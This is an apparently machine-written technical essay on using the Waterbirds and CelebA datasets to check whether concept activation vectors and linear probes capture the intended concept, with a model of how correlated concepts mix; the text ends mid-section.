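# Waterbirds and CelebA as tests of concept-based interpretability methods, and the limits of those tests

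## The two datasets and why they are used to test concept vectors

Concept-based interpretability describes the inside of a neural network in terms of ideas people already have, called concepts. For an image classifier, concepts are properties a person can label in a photograph, such as "striped", "water background" or "blond hair". Researchers look for a direction in the network's internal numbers that stands for one concept, then measure how moving along that direction changes the network's output.

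A concept vector may not represent the concept it is named after. Photographs of lakes often have ducks in them, so a vector learned from lake photographs might represent water, ducks, or a blend of both. Researchers often use two image datasets, Waterbirds and CelebA, to check for this problem. Waterbirds consists of composite pictures in which the type of bird usually matches the background. CelebA consists of celebrity portraits in which most of the people with blond hair are women. Both datasets took their present form in research on accurate classifiers that fail on unusual cases, and much of what makes them convenient for testing interpretability methods comes from that earlier purpose.

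### Activations, probes and concept vectors

An image network computes in layers, and each layer turns the previous layer's numbers into new ones. For an image $x$, a layer $l$ with $m$ units produces $m$ numbers, called its activations and written $f_l(x)$. We can treat these activations as a point in $m$-dimensional space.

To find out whether the activations carry some piece of information, an experimenter can train a second, very small classifier on them and leave the network itself frozen. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced this tool, which most papers now call a linear probe. The experimenter runs labelled images through the network, records the activations, and fits a weight vector $w$ and an offset $b$ so that $w \cdot f_l(x) + b$ comes out positive for images with the property and negative for images without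 it. Logistic regression is a common way to do the fitting. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, fit probes for bird type and hair colour to a network's final layer by minimising

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\left(1+e^{-y_i\,w\cdot f_l(x_i)}\right)+\tau\lVert w\rVert^2$$

Here $y_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$ depending on the label of image $i$, and $\tau$ sets the size of a penalty on large weights. The formula omits the offset for simplicity. The probe's accuracy is the share of held-out images it classifies correctly. Alain and Bengio observed that linear separability increases layer by layer with depth.

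A concept vector is a direction in activation space meant to represent one concept. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced a version called the concept activation vector, or CAV. In their running example, an analyst wants to know how much stripes matter to a network that recognises zebras. She collects pictures of striped objects and a set of random pictures, passes both sets through the network, and trains a linear classifier, or probe, to tell their activations apart. The CAV is the unit vector perpendicular to the classifier's decision boundary and pointing to the striped side, so $v = w/\lVert w\rVert$, where $w$ is the classifier's weight vector. The pictures need not come from the network's training data, and "striped" need not be one of its classes. For one class, Kim and colleagues used only 30 pictures per concept, taken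 from an image search engine.

A simpler recipe needs no classifier at all. The analyst averages the activations of the images with the concept, averages those of the images without it, and subtracts:

$$v=\text{mean of } f_l(x) \text{ with the concept}-\text{mean of } f_l(x) \text{ without it}$$

This is the mean-difference vector. For yes/no labels it is the same thing as the Pattern-CAV, a name that some papers prefer.

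Having a stripe direction does not yet tell the analyst whether the network relies on stripes. The next step uses the rest of the network. Let $h_{l,k}$ be the function that takes the activations at layer $l$ to the network's raw output for class $k$, here "zebra". For each zebra photograph Kim and colleagues compute how fast that output rises as the activations move a tiny distance along the CAV:

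$$S_{C,k,l}(x)=\nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x))\cdot v_C^l$$

The TCAV score ("testing with CAVs") is the share of photographs of the class for which this number is positive:

$$\text{TCAV}=\frac{|\{x\in X_k : S_{C,k,l}(x)>0\}|}{|X_k|}$$

If a step towards "striped" raises the zebra output in 90 of 100 zebra photographs, the score is 0.9, regardless of how large each rise is.

Training on any two sets of images produces a CAV, even if both sets are random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times with new random images, and keep a concept only if a t-test shows that its scores differ from 0.5. In their experiments, this test rejected a CAV for "dotted" that had produced a high score for zebras at one layer.

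### Why a stable vector can still be the wrong one

The repeated training guards against noise, but not against a stable direction that represents something other than the intended concept. If every lake photograph in the example set had ducks in it, all 500 runs would produce similar vectors, and the analyst still would not know whether they represented water or ducks. Measuring concept alignment, the degree to which a vector captures the intended concept rather than something correlated with it, takes a different kind of evidence.

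One of the two sorts of evidence that Kim and colleagues offered was visual. They took a CAV learned from pictures of chief executives, used it to rank pictures of stripes, and found pinstripes at the top. They count this in favour of the vector and suggest that the pinstripes may relate to the ties or suits chief executives may wear. But a vector for "suit" would have ranked the pictures in the same way, so the ranking does not show which of the two concepts the vector represents. They also point out that such rankings can expose biases in the example pictures. A similar doubt applies to one of their more striking results, that the concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron" in a widely used network. The finding is plausible, but gender was not among the network's labels, so there was no ready way to test the vector on pictures of men in aprons.

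Their second piece of evidence came from data they had built for the purpose. They wrote captions into photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and trained four networks, each on a version with a different share of wrong captions. A network could learn to classify by the picture or by the caption. They then tested the networks on photographs without captions, where a network that relied on captions should do badly. By this measure, the networks classified cabs from the picture regardless of the share of wrong captions, while for cucumbers their reliance on the picture varied with that share. The TCAV scores followed the same pattern. Fifty paid raters who looked at saliency maps instead (heat maps that mark the pixels behind a prediction) picked the more important of the two concepts 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

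In the caption experiment, either of two properties could explain the label, the experimenter knows both properties for every image, and in some images they correspond to different labels. Waterbirds and CelebA are public datasets with the same design, and many groups already use them.

### How Waterbirds was made

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds to study classifiers that judge an object by its background. The birds come from CUB, a collection of bird photographs labelled by species, each with a segmentation mask that marks which pixels belong to the bird. Sagawa and colleagues grouped the species into two classes. Seabirds such as albatrosses, gulls, pelicans and puffins, and waterfowl such as mallards and grebes, became "waterbirds", and all other species became "landbirds".

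They then used the masks to cut each bird out of its photograph and paste it onto a scene from Places, a collection of photographs sorted by type of location. Water backgrounds are oceans or natural lakes, and land backgrounds are bamboo or broadleaf forests. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water backgrounds and 95% of landbirds on land backgrounds.

They divided each class in the validation and test sets evenly between water and land, because at the training proportions the test set would have held too few waterbirds on land to measure accuracy on them. They could do this because they constructed the images themselves, and they stress that in a typical application the validation data would be as skewed as the training data. Not every later experiment uses this even split. Holstege and colleagues describe benchmarks in which both the training and validation sets contain the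 correlation, so a reader who compares two Waterbirds results should check which split each one used.

### How CelebA became a two-property test

CelebA is much larger than Waterbirds, and its images are not composites. It contains 202,599 celebrity images, each labeled for 40 attributes, according to *Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling* (2024). Sagawa and colleagues made it a companion to Waterbirds by using Blond_Hair as the label to predict and Male as the attribute correlated with it. They kept the official training, validation and test splits, so the skew in the training set persists in the other two.

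In both datasets, the label is spuriously correlated with another property, meaning that the correlation holds in the training data but the property does not define the label. For example, a forest background does not make a bird a landbird. If a trained model uses the correlated property to predict the label, that property is a shortcut.

Each dataset has two labels and two values of the correlate, which make four combinations, called groups. *Mind the GAP* (Rudner, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists the size of every group in both datasets, and *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) gives the same figures for Waterbirds. The percentages here are calculated from those counts.

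| Dataset | Group | Training images | Share of training set | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 642 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 642 |
| CelebA | Non-blond woman | 71,629 | 44.0% | 9,767 |
| CelebA | Non-blond man | 66,874 | 41.1% | 7,535 |
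| CelebA | Blond woman | 22,880 | 14.1% | 2,480 |
| CelebA | Blond man | 1,387 | 0.9% | 180 |

A minority group is one in which the usual correlation does not hold, so it is rare in the training data. Waterbirds has two minority groups, landbirds on water and waterbirds on land, while CelebA has only one, blond men.

The table shows that the correlations in the two datasets are structured quite differently, though papers tend to mention the datasets together. In Waterbirds, each property strongly predicts the other. Of the 1,241 training images with water in the background, 85% show a waterbird; of the 3,554 with land, fewer than 2% do. The correlation coefficient between the two yes/no labels is 0.87. In CelebA, the skew is almost entirely among blonds, 94% of whom are women. People without blond hair are 52% women and 48% men, so knowing that somebody is not blond barely helps predict their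 gender. The coefficient between "blond" and "male" is only about −0.31.

The correlates also differ in how clearly they can be located. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026), which describes a method for finding bias-related concepts in image patches, reports that the Waterbirds bias is in the background, while gender cues in CelebA are spread over several regions of the face, including the eyes and hairline. Under that patch-based approach, no single direction could represent gender. Gender in CelebA is also correlated with other attributes. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) shows that the correlations among CelebA concepts form two blocks, one of attributes associated with women and one of attributes associated with men. A vector for "male" therefore has a vaguer target than a vector for "water background", and its failures are harder to explain.

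### What a standard network does with them

Standard training minimises the average loss over the training set, a procedure known as empirical risk minimisation or ERM. Average accuracy is the matching way to grade the result. Worst-group accuracy is stricter: it is the model's accuracy on whichever group it handles worst,

$$\text{worst-group accuracy}=\min_{g}\,\text{acc}_g$$

where $\text{acc}_g$ is the share of test images in group $g$ that the model classifies correctly.

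Sagawa and colleagues used standard training to fine-tune a pretrained ResNet-50, a widely used image network. On Waterbirds, it reached 97.3% average accuracy and 60.0% worst-group accuracy. On CelebA, its average accuracy was 94.8%, but its worst-group accuracy was 41.1%, below the 50% expected from guessing at random between two answers.

The average hides so much because of how Sagawa and colleagues compute it for Waterbirds. The test set is balanced, so they weight each group's accuracy by its share of the training set. Waterbirds on land count for only 1.2% of the total, so a model could get all of them wrong and still have an average as high as 98.8%.

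The networks had learned the rare images in the training set, where accuracy on the worst group was at least 99.9%. A network with enough capacity can use the background to classify the common images and memorise the 56 exceptions one by one, but this doesn't help it classify new waterbirds on land. When Sagawa and colleagues made memorising harder, the shortcut became more visible. Under a strong penalty on large weights, worst-group accuracy fell to 21.3% on Waterbirds and 37.8% on CelebA. When they stopped training after a single pass through the data, it fell to 6.7% and 25.0%. Average accuracy stayed above 93% in both cases.

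A ResNet-50 can learn to avoid most of these failures, but standard training gives it little reason to. Sagawa and colleagues also trained the same architecture with group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises the loss on the worst group instead of the average loss. After tuning, that model classified 91.4% of the worst group correctly on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA, against 63.7% and 47.8% for standard training with the same tuning.

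Holstege and colleagues propose a reason for the preference, at least for a classifier fitted on the final layer. The penalty on large weights favours directions along which the activations vary a lot, because a small weight on such a direction is enough to affect the output. If the background produces large variation, a probe for bird type will tend to rely on it. Rescaling the activations so that all directions vary equally ("whitening") raised the worst-group accuracy of their Waterbirds probe by 13.5 percentage points. The activations therefore contained information about the bird that the ordinary probe had used poorly.

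### The argument for using them as a test

The case for taking concept vectors to these two datasets seldom appears in one place, but it comes down to this:

1. Every image has a label for both properties, the one that defines the class and the one that correlates with it.
2. A network that has had standard training on the data leans on the correlate.
3. In the minority groups the two properties come apart, and the test set contains images from those groups.

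Therefore a researcher can check a vector for one property on the very images where the other property disagrees with it.

Suppose a vector labeled "water background" actually separates waterbirds from landbirds, and does so without error. On images in the training proportions, it would sort 4,555 of 4,795 correctly by background, or 95%. On the balanced test set, it would sort 2,897 of 5,794 correctly, which is exactly half. Scores for the four groups would also reveal the error, because the vector would give high scores to waterbirds in a forest and low scores to landbirds on a lake, while a real background vector would do the opposite.

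In CelebA, by contrast, a "male" vector that actually tracked "not blond" would be right on only 55% of the training images, so it would be easy to recognise as a bad one. The main risk is partial mixing, where a gender vector also partly tracks hair colour or a hair-colour vector partly tracks gender. The images of blond people are the best place to check for this.

The first premise is the least contested and probably the main reason the datasets are popular, because labels for the correlate are scarce outside benchmarks. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) compared five ways of correcting models that rely on shortcuts, and all but one needed such labels. They write that annotating by hand is often infeasible, and the automated tool they tried struggled with complex features and very small groups. Two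 of the five methods use a CAV to capture the direction of the unwanted property, and one of those suppresses that direction in the activations by projection. Alignment therefore has some practical importance, since a misaligned vector would make that method suppress the wrong direction.

The second premise matters for two reasons. It makes it likely that the activations encode the correlate, since a network that ignored backgrounds might retain little information about them. It also provides a known answer for checking importance scores, because if a network demonstrably uses water to recognise waterbirds, a TCAV score for "water background" should reflect that. But the premise is about a particular trained network, and the dataset alone does not guarantee it. With standard training, Sagawa and colleagues obtained worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds between 6.7% and 63.7%, depending on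 the settings, and Rudner and colleagues report 74.9% for their own standard model. Whether newer architectures still take the shortcut also has to be tested. Anyone relying on the premise has to measure worst-group accuracy on the network under study.

Low worst-group accuracy is also stronger evidence of a shortcut in Waterbirds than in CelebA. In Waterbirds, the birds placed on land backgrounds are chosen at random, so if a model does worse on waterbirds over land than on waterbirds over water, the background is the likely cause. In CelebA, the photographs of blond men and blond women may also differ in make-up, hair length, lighting or shade of blond, and an accuracy gap between the two groups does not show which of these the model used. An experiment by Sagawa and colleagues illustrates how loosely the label Male is tied to what the model picks up. They trained a group DRO model with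 the attribute Wearing Lipstick in place of Male, along with four unrelated attributes. It still reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original four groups, compared with 86.7% when Male was used and 37.8% for standard training.

Waterbirds satisfies the third premise by design, because its test set splits each class evenly between land and water backgrounds. CelebA satisfies it because its test set includes 180 blond men.

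Researchers have used the datasets for both purposes. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) applies a method to Waterbirds that extracts concepts without a predefined list. Some of the top six concepts describe the bird, and others describe the surroundings. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* targets the shortcut itself in both datasets. In September 2026, Holstege and colleagues still listed the two datasets among the commonly used benchmarks for spurious correlations, with ResNet-50 as the standard network.

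Every such experiment also has to choose which images to learn the vector from, a choice the argument does not cover. If a researcher takes the examples for "water background" from the Waterbirds training set, 85% of the water pictures show waterbirds and 98% of the land pictures show landbirds. The resulting vector may therefore mix water with waterbirds, even though the labels are correct.

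## What theory predicts when two concepts are correlated

A "water background" vector learned from the Waterbirds training images can also encode bird type. How much it does so depends on the correlation between bird type and background, the noise in the activations and the method used to find the vector. A model with only two concepts is enough to estimate this roughly.

### One direction for the bird and one for the background

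Suppose a network stores the two properties separately. Let $y$ be 1 for a waterbird and 0 for a landbird, let $a$ be 1 for water and 0 for land, and let the activations of an image be

$$z = y\,u + a\,w + \varepsilon$$

Here $u$ and $w$ are perpendicular unit vectors, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise independent of both properties. The true background direction is $w$, which a well-aligned concept vector would recover. Assuming separate directions for the two properties is generous, since a real network may not separate them at all.

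The mean-difference vector for the background compares the average activation of water pictures with that of land pictures. The noise averages out. Water pictures contribute all of $w$, plus a share of $u$ equal to the proportion of them that show waterbirds. Land pictures contribute only their own, smaller share of $u$. Subtracting one average from the other gives

$$v_a = w + \big[P(y=1\mid a=1)-P(y=1\mid a=0)\big]\,u$$

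The bracketed term is the weight of the bird direction $u$ in the background vector. The numbers below are original calculations from the group counts, not published results. In Waterbirds, the share of waterbirds is 0.852 among images with water backgrounds and 0.016 among those with land backgrounds, so the bracketed term is 0.836. The cosine between the background vector and the true background direction $w$ is 0.77, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle. The same calculation for a "waterbird" vector gives $u + 0.900\,w$, which has a cosine of 0.74 with $u$.

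The two vectors are therefore almost the same. Their cosine similarity is 0.99, an angle of about 8 degrees, although the directions they are meant to represent are 90 degrees apart.

For CelebA, $y$ stands for blond hair and $a$ for male. The phi coefficient in the table is the ordinary correlation coefficient for two yes/no labels.

| | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Phi coefficient | 0.87 | −0.31 |
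| Vector for the correlate | $w + 0.84u$ | $w - 0.22u$ |
| Its cosine with the true direction | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| Vector for the label (waterbird, blond) | $u + 0.90w$ | $u - 0.43w$ |
| Its cosine with the true direction | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Cosine between the two vectors | 0.99 | −0.58 |

Mixing is much milder in CelebA, and it affects the two vectors unequally. The share of blonds is 22 percentage points lower among men than among women, while the share of men is 43 points lower among blonds than among non-blonds. The blond vector therefore picks up about twice as much gender as the gender vector picks up hair colour, so a researcher who tests only a "male" vector on CelebA is testing the easier case.

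The last row of the table affects how to interpret similarities between concept vectors. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* explains that concept vectors trained one at a time on correlated data align or oppose each other. In the additive model, this happens even though the network represents the two properties at right angles. A cosine of −0.58 between "male" and "blond" would therefore not be evidence that the network had merged them, because the group sizes alone produce it.

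These figures assume that bird and background move the activations equally far. The cosine of the Waterbirds background vector with $w$ would rise to 0.92 if the background signal were twice as strong as the bird signal, and fall to 0.51 if it were half as strong. I expect fine-tuning on bird labels to strengthen the bird signal, but that is a guess, and someone would have to measure it in the particular network.

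TCAV scores can exaggerate even slight mixing, because they measure only how often a step along the vector raises the output, not by how much. If a network's "waterbird" output depends on $u$ alone, a step along $w$ does not change it, but a step along the mixed background vector raises it in every image. The TCAV score is then 1, so water appears to have a strong influence on the output when it has none. In CelebA, the "male" vector has a cosine of 0.98 with the true direction, yet if a network's "blond" output depends only on hair colour, the vector still gets a score of 0, the strongest possible sign of a negative influence.

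### What a linear classifier finds

Without noise, a linear classifier does better than the mean difference. Every Waterbirds image then falls on one of four points, one per group, and the background coordinate alone classifies every background correctly. A least-squares fit to the background label gives exactly $w$, however strong the correlation, as long as each group contains at least one image.

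Noise takes this advantage away. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction, the least-squares classifier's weights on the two directions have the ratio

$$\frac{\text{weight on } u}{\text{weight on } w} = b\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + r}$$

where $b$ is the bracket from the mean-difference formula (0.836 for Waterbirds) and $r$ is the variance in bird type that remains once the background is known. For two yes/no labels, $r = P(y{=}1)\,P(y{=}0)\,(1-\phi^2)$, which comes to 0.044 in Waterbirds. When the noise is far below $r$, the ratio is close to zero and the classifier finds the background. When it is far above $r$, the ratio approaches $b$ and the classifier gives the same answer as the mean difference.

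The classifier's cosine with the true background direction is 0.99 at a noise variance of 0.01, 0.87 at 0.1, and 0.78 at 1, where it is barely better than the mean difference's 0.77. A stronger correlation is harmful in two ways, since it makes $b$ larger and $r$ smaller.

The classifier drifts from the true direction $w$ because, under noise, the background coordinate alone misclassifies some images, and the bird provides extra evidence about the background. At a noise variance of 0.1, a threshold along $w$ classifies the background correctly in 94.3% of images in every group. A threshold along the mean-difference vector, placed halfway between the two common groups, is 96.7% accurate at the training proportions, but only 58% accurate in the minority groups and 78% accurate on a test set with equal groups. Choosing between the two directions by held-out accuracy on skewed data would therefore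 wrongly favor the mean-difference vector.

### Filters and patterns

Brain researchers faced a related problem before concept vectors existed. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) asked whether the weights of a classifier trained on brain recordings show where in the brain a signal comes from. In their simplest example, one sensor records the signal plus a disturbance such as a heartbeat, $x_1 = s + d$, and a second sensor records only the disturbance, $x_2 = d$. The best way to recover the signal is to subtract the second recording from the first, which means weights of $(1,-1)$. The second sensor therefore gets as large a weight as the first, even though it records no signal.

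Haufe and colleagues call such a weight vector a filter because it specifies how to extract the signal. A pattern describes how the signal appears in the data, and in this example the pattern is $(1,0)$. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses the same example and calls $d$ a suppressor, a variable that carries no signal but helps cancel noise.

A filter can point in a very different direction from the pattern. In a second example from Haufe and colleagues, two classes differ only in the first channel, but the noise is correlated across both channels. The best linear classifier has weights proportional to $(1,2)$, so the channel without class information gets the larger weight. The cosine between this filter and the pattern is 0.45, lower than any in the Waterbirds calculation, even though no second concept is correlated with the label.

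For a filter $f$ that extracts a single quantity, the corresponding pattern is

$$p \propto \Sigma_x f$$

where $\Sigma_x$ is the covariance matrix of the data. With a least-squares classifier, this equals the covariance of each channel with the label, up to scale. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, carried the idea over to concept vectors. Their Pattern-CAV, which for yes/no labels is the mean-difference vector, is the covariance between activations and concept label divided by the variance of the label.

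Haufe and colleagues also compared patterns with filters in a simulation with 64 channels, in which 10% of the data was signal, 60% a distractor and 30% noise. Across 100 simulated datasets, patterns correlated with the true signal pattern at 0.96 to 0.99, while the three filters correlated with it at 0.44, 0.65 and 0.76, depending on how the classifier penalised large weights. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) also favours patterns, deriving that they give the suppressor no importance in its model.

 

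The distractors in these examples are statistically independent of the signal. Pahde and colleagues treat anything unrelated to the concept label as a distractor and leave separating correlated concepts to future research. But in Waterbirds, bird type is closely related to the background label, so the pattern includes it in full. The pattern is $w + 0.84u$ at every noise level, while the classifier gives a vector somewhere between that and $w$.

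Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that neither filters nor patterns can disentangle correlated brain processes. They still consider patterns interpretable, because correlated processes do depend on each other statistically. This view is reasonable for describing how pictures with water differ from pictures without it, since one difference is that the pictures with water contain more waterbirds. It is less helpful for finding a vector for water alone.

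Which method is safer therefore depends on the data. The pattern works better when the main problem is unrelated noise that is stronger in some directions than in others, and Pahde and colleagues' own experiments favour it. If the main problem is instead a correlated concept, and the noise is equally strong in all directions, the classifier can only be better. Both methods remain in use. According to *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025), the original TCAV code defaults to a linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates two sets of points by the widest gap. *ConEx* (2026), a method for drawing concept-based saliency maps, uses the difference of means on the grounds that it is more robust to perturbations.

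### A proof that probes use correlated features

In the calculations above, the classifier turns towards the bird because doing so improves its accuracy. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a probe can do this even when it has no accuracy to gain. Their setting favours the probe:

- The network is frozen, and its activations split cleanly into concept features and main-task features.
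- The concept features alone can sort every training example correctly, with a linear boundary.
- The activations are centred on zero, and training picks the boundary with the largest margin, meaning the greatest distance to the nearest examples.

The remaining assumption involves the correlation between the two concepts. The clean probe uses only concept features, and the assumption is about the few examples closest to its boundary. The main-task features must be able to separate these examples by concept label. If they can, the trained probe gives non-zero weight to main-task features.

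In the proof, the clean probe is tilted slightly towards the main-task features. This moves all the closest examples away from the boundary, because the main-task features agree with their labels. Other examples may move closer, but they start far enough away that a slight tilt doesn't reduce the margin. The tilted probe therefore has a larger margin than the clean one, so training would not have produced the clean probe.

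For Waterbirds, the condition would hold if the pictures whose backgrounds are hardest to tell apart all showed the bird that usually appears with that background. It fails in the noise-free model because all four groups lie equally close to the boundary, including the minority groups, whose birds don't match their backgrounds. A classifier can therefore recover $w$ exactly in that model.

The lemma proves that the unwanted weight is not zero but does not give its size, a weaker result than the paper's title may suggest. Its condition is also easy to meet in a layer with hundreds of main-task dimensions, because some direction will nearly always separate a handful of examples, whether or not the two labels are correlated. The probe may then pick up a trace of an arbitrary feature and still be a good concept vector. The additive model is cruder, but it estimates the size of the error.

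The training method also matters, because logistic regression approaches the largest-margin solution on separable data only with unlimited training and no penalty on large weights. In practice, concept vectors usually come from penalised or briefly trained classifiers. Kumar and colleagues name the frozen representation as a limitation of the theory. The assumptions of clean separation are less concerning, since they make the probe's task easier than it would be in a real network.

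### Deleting a mixed vector

To delete a direction $\hat v$ of length 1, a researcher subtracts each activation's component along it:

$$z' = z - (z\cdot\hat v)\,\hat v$$

Deleting $\hat v = w$ removes the background signal and leaves the bird signal unchanged. The Waterbirds mean-difference vector, scaled to length 1, is $0.64u + 0.77w$. Deleting it shrinks the bird signal to 77% of its length and the background signal to 64%. Both remaining signals lie along the same line, where an image's position is $0.77y - 0.64a$, plus noise.

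| Group | Position after deletion |
|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 0 |
| Waterbird on water | 0.13 |
| Waterbird on land | 0.77 |
| Landbird on water | −0.64 |

The two common groups used to differ by a full unit in the bird direction and are now only 0.13 apart. At the training proportions, water and land pictures have the same average position, so a least-squares probe finds no trace of the background. On a set with equal groups, these averages differ by 0.64, and the background is readable again with its sign reversed.

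Suppose a bird classifier ignores the background and checks only whether the activation's component along $u$ exceeds 0.5. After the deletion, a typical waterbird on water has a component of 0.10, so the classifier labels it a landbird, but a waterbird on land has a component of 0.59 and is still labeled a waterbird. The deletion has made the classifier depend on the background, so a researcher would be wrong to infer from the drop in accuracy that it relied on the background before.

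Kumar and colleagues prove a general version of this for iterative null-space projection, a method that repeatedly trains a probe and deletes its direction. Under the assumptions of their lemma, the first deletion either mixes concept and main-task features or, if the probe used no concept features, damages only the main-task features. Later deletions cannot undo this damage, and enough of them can erase everything in the representation. They prove a related result for adversarial removal, which trains a representation so that a probe cannot recover the concept. A representation that still depends on the concept can have the same probe accuracy as one that does not, but a larger margin on the main task, so training may produce it instead.

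They also tested the prediction on text classifiers, where the assumptions were not guaranteed to hold. They started from classifiers that did not use the unwanted concept, so a correct deletion should have changed nothing. On a dataset of sentence pairs, repeated deletion reduced the classifier to random guessing at every level of correlation they tested, except when there was no correlation. They measured correlation as the share of examples in which the two labels agree, so 0.5 means no correlation. By that measure, Waterbirds scores 0.95, while CelebA scores only 0.55 when "blond" is matched to "female". The additive model also predicts that deletion should do less damage on CelebA, since deleting its mixed "male" vector leaves 98% of the length of the hair-colour signal.

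### Equal groups and other remedies

The bracket in the mean-difference formula depends on the images used to learn the vector, not on the network's training data, so even a network trained without the correlation can yield a mixed vector. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in *ICON decomposition*. They trained a skin-cancer classifier on images without a certain microscope artefact, so the network could not have learned to rely on it. They then examined the classifier with image sets in which the artefact was increasingly correlated with melanoma. As that correlation rose from 0.30 to 0.94, the importance that a linear probe assigned to the artefact also rose, to as much as 12% of the total over all the concepts tested.

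The mixing disappears if the images are chosen so that waterbirds make up the same share of the water pictures as of the land pictures. The bracket is then zero, and both the mean difference and the least-squares classifier point along $w$ at any noise level. The usual way to do this is to draw the same number of images from each of the four groups. The smallest Waterbirds group has 56 training images, so a balanced set holds at most $4 \times 56 = 224$, under 5% of the 4,795 available. CelebA's smallest group has 1,387 images, so a balanced set can hold $4 \times 1{,}387 = 5{,}548$.

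A vector learned from 224 images has more random error, and that error adds up over the dimensions of the layer. The next table compares four ways to compute the background vector, assuming a noise variance of 0.1 in each affected dimension. The last two columns give the approximate cosine with $w$ when the noise affects 100 dimensions and when it affects all 2,048 in the final layer of a ResNet-50.

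| Recipe | Images | Amount of bird | Cosine, 100 dimensions | Cosine, 2,048 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference, all images | 4,795 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Mean difference, four equal groups | 224 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| Mean difference, landbirds only | 3,682 | 0 | 0.97 | 0.68 |
| Regression on both labels | 4,795 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.73 |

With noise in every dimension, the balanced vector is further from the truth than the mixed one. Its error is less harmful, though, because it points in no particular direction, and deleting it would remove little of the information about the bird. Strict balancing still wastes much of Waterbirds. Kumar and colleagues train their clean reference probes on examples that share one main-task label. Here that could mean using only landbirds, and the vector would then be estimated from 184 water images instead of 112. Regression on both labels uses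 every image and models the activations as the sum of a bird effect and a background effect. Both alternatives assume that the background shifts the activations in the same way for both kinds of bird, whereas equal groups would average over any difference.

Accounting for several concepts at once also helped in a simulation by Rane and colleagues, where they knew which concepts mattered. When they raised the correlation between irrelevant and relevant concepts from 0 to 0.6, a linear probe's importance scores for the irrelevant ones grew by a factor of 8 to 12. The scores from their own method, which estimates each concept's share of the variance given all the others, barely changed. Scores from a more conventional method that also controls for the other concepts did not grow with the correlation either, but even when nothing was correlated, its scores for irrelevant concepts were three to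 seven times as high as those from their method.

The released Waterbirds training set has too few minority images, but this could be fixed, because Sagawa and colleagues published scripts for building new versions with different group sizes. CelebA consists of real photographs, so nobody can add blond men to it this way.

Another remedy keeps the skewed data and constrains the vectors. In *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024) fit a classifier for the background and one for the bird at the same time and require their weight vectors to be perpendicular. If the background vector leans towards the bird, the bird vector has to lean away from the background, which makes its predictions worse, so the joint fit discourages the lean. The constraint is correct by construction in the additive model but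 may not be in a trained network, where they caution that training could have mixed the two sets of features or dropped one. If the network represents water and waterbirds in overlapping directions, a vector from balanced data will show the overlap, whereas the perpendicular constraint will hide it.

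## Artefacts of yes/no concepts and two-class tasks

So far, each property has had one vector, such as the one from land to water. In Waterbirds, computing a "land" vector too and scoring "water" and "land" separately adds no information, because every image without a water background has a land background. Several results of such a test follow from the labels alone and would be the same for any network.

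### Swapping the labels flips the vector

For the mean difference, the flip is immediate. If $\mu$ stands for the average activation of the images with each background, then

$$v_{\text{land}}=\mu_{\text{land}}-\mu_{\text{water}}=-v_{\text{water}}$$

Logistic regression behaves in the same way. Its loss depends on each label $y_i$ only through the product $y_i(w\cdot f_l(x_i)+b)$, and its penalty on large weights depends only on the length of $w$. Swapping the labels changes the sign of every $y_i$, so changing the signs of $w$ and $b$ as well leaves every product unchanged. The penalty also ensures that there is only one best weight vector for each labelling, so if $w$ is the best one for "water", $-w$ is the best one for "land". The same argument covers least squares and linear support vector machines.

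The two vectors therefore have a cosine of −1. An untrained network also gives −1, and so does a meaningless concept, so this value is not evidence that the network represents water and land as opposites. For example, if CelebA were split into odd and even file numbers, the "odd" and "even" vectors would also point in exactly opposite directions. In practice, training noise may leave the cosine slightly above −1, because the two classifiers were trained on different random samples or stopped training early.

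A weaker version of this effect appears with more than two concepts. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) trained networks on Elements, a synthetic dataset of coloured, textured shapes. The vectors for mutually exclusive colours often had negative cosine similarity, so the "red" vector also encoded "not blue" and "not green". They attribute this to the model, which they say has learned that red rules out blue.

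Some negative similarity would arise with any network, though. Suppose $K$ equally common concepts exclude each other and each mean-difference vector compares one concept with the rest. These vectors add up to zero, and if they are equally long, their average cosine must be

$$-\frac{1}{K-1}$$

The cosine is −1 for two concepts, −0.5 for three and −0.2 for six. Nicolson and colleagues found weaker negative cosines in a version of Elements with more concepts per group, and they suggest the number of concepts as the reason. Their vectors came from classifiers and their images held four objects each, so their cosines need not match these values exactly.

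### Four TCAV scores from one number

Reversing a vector reverses the sign of every derivative behind its TCAV score, so the images that counted for "water" no longer count for "land", and the others now do:

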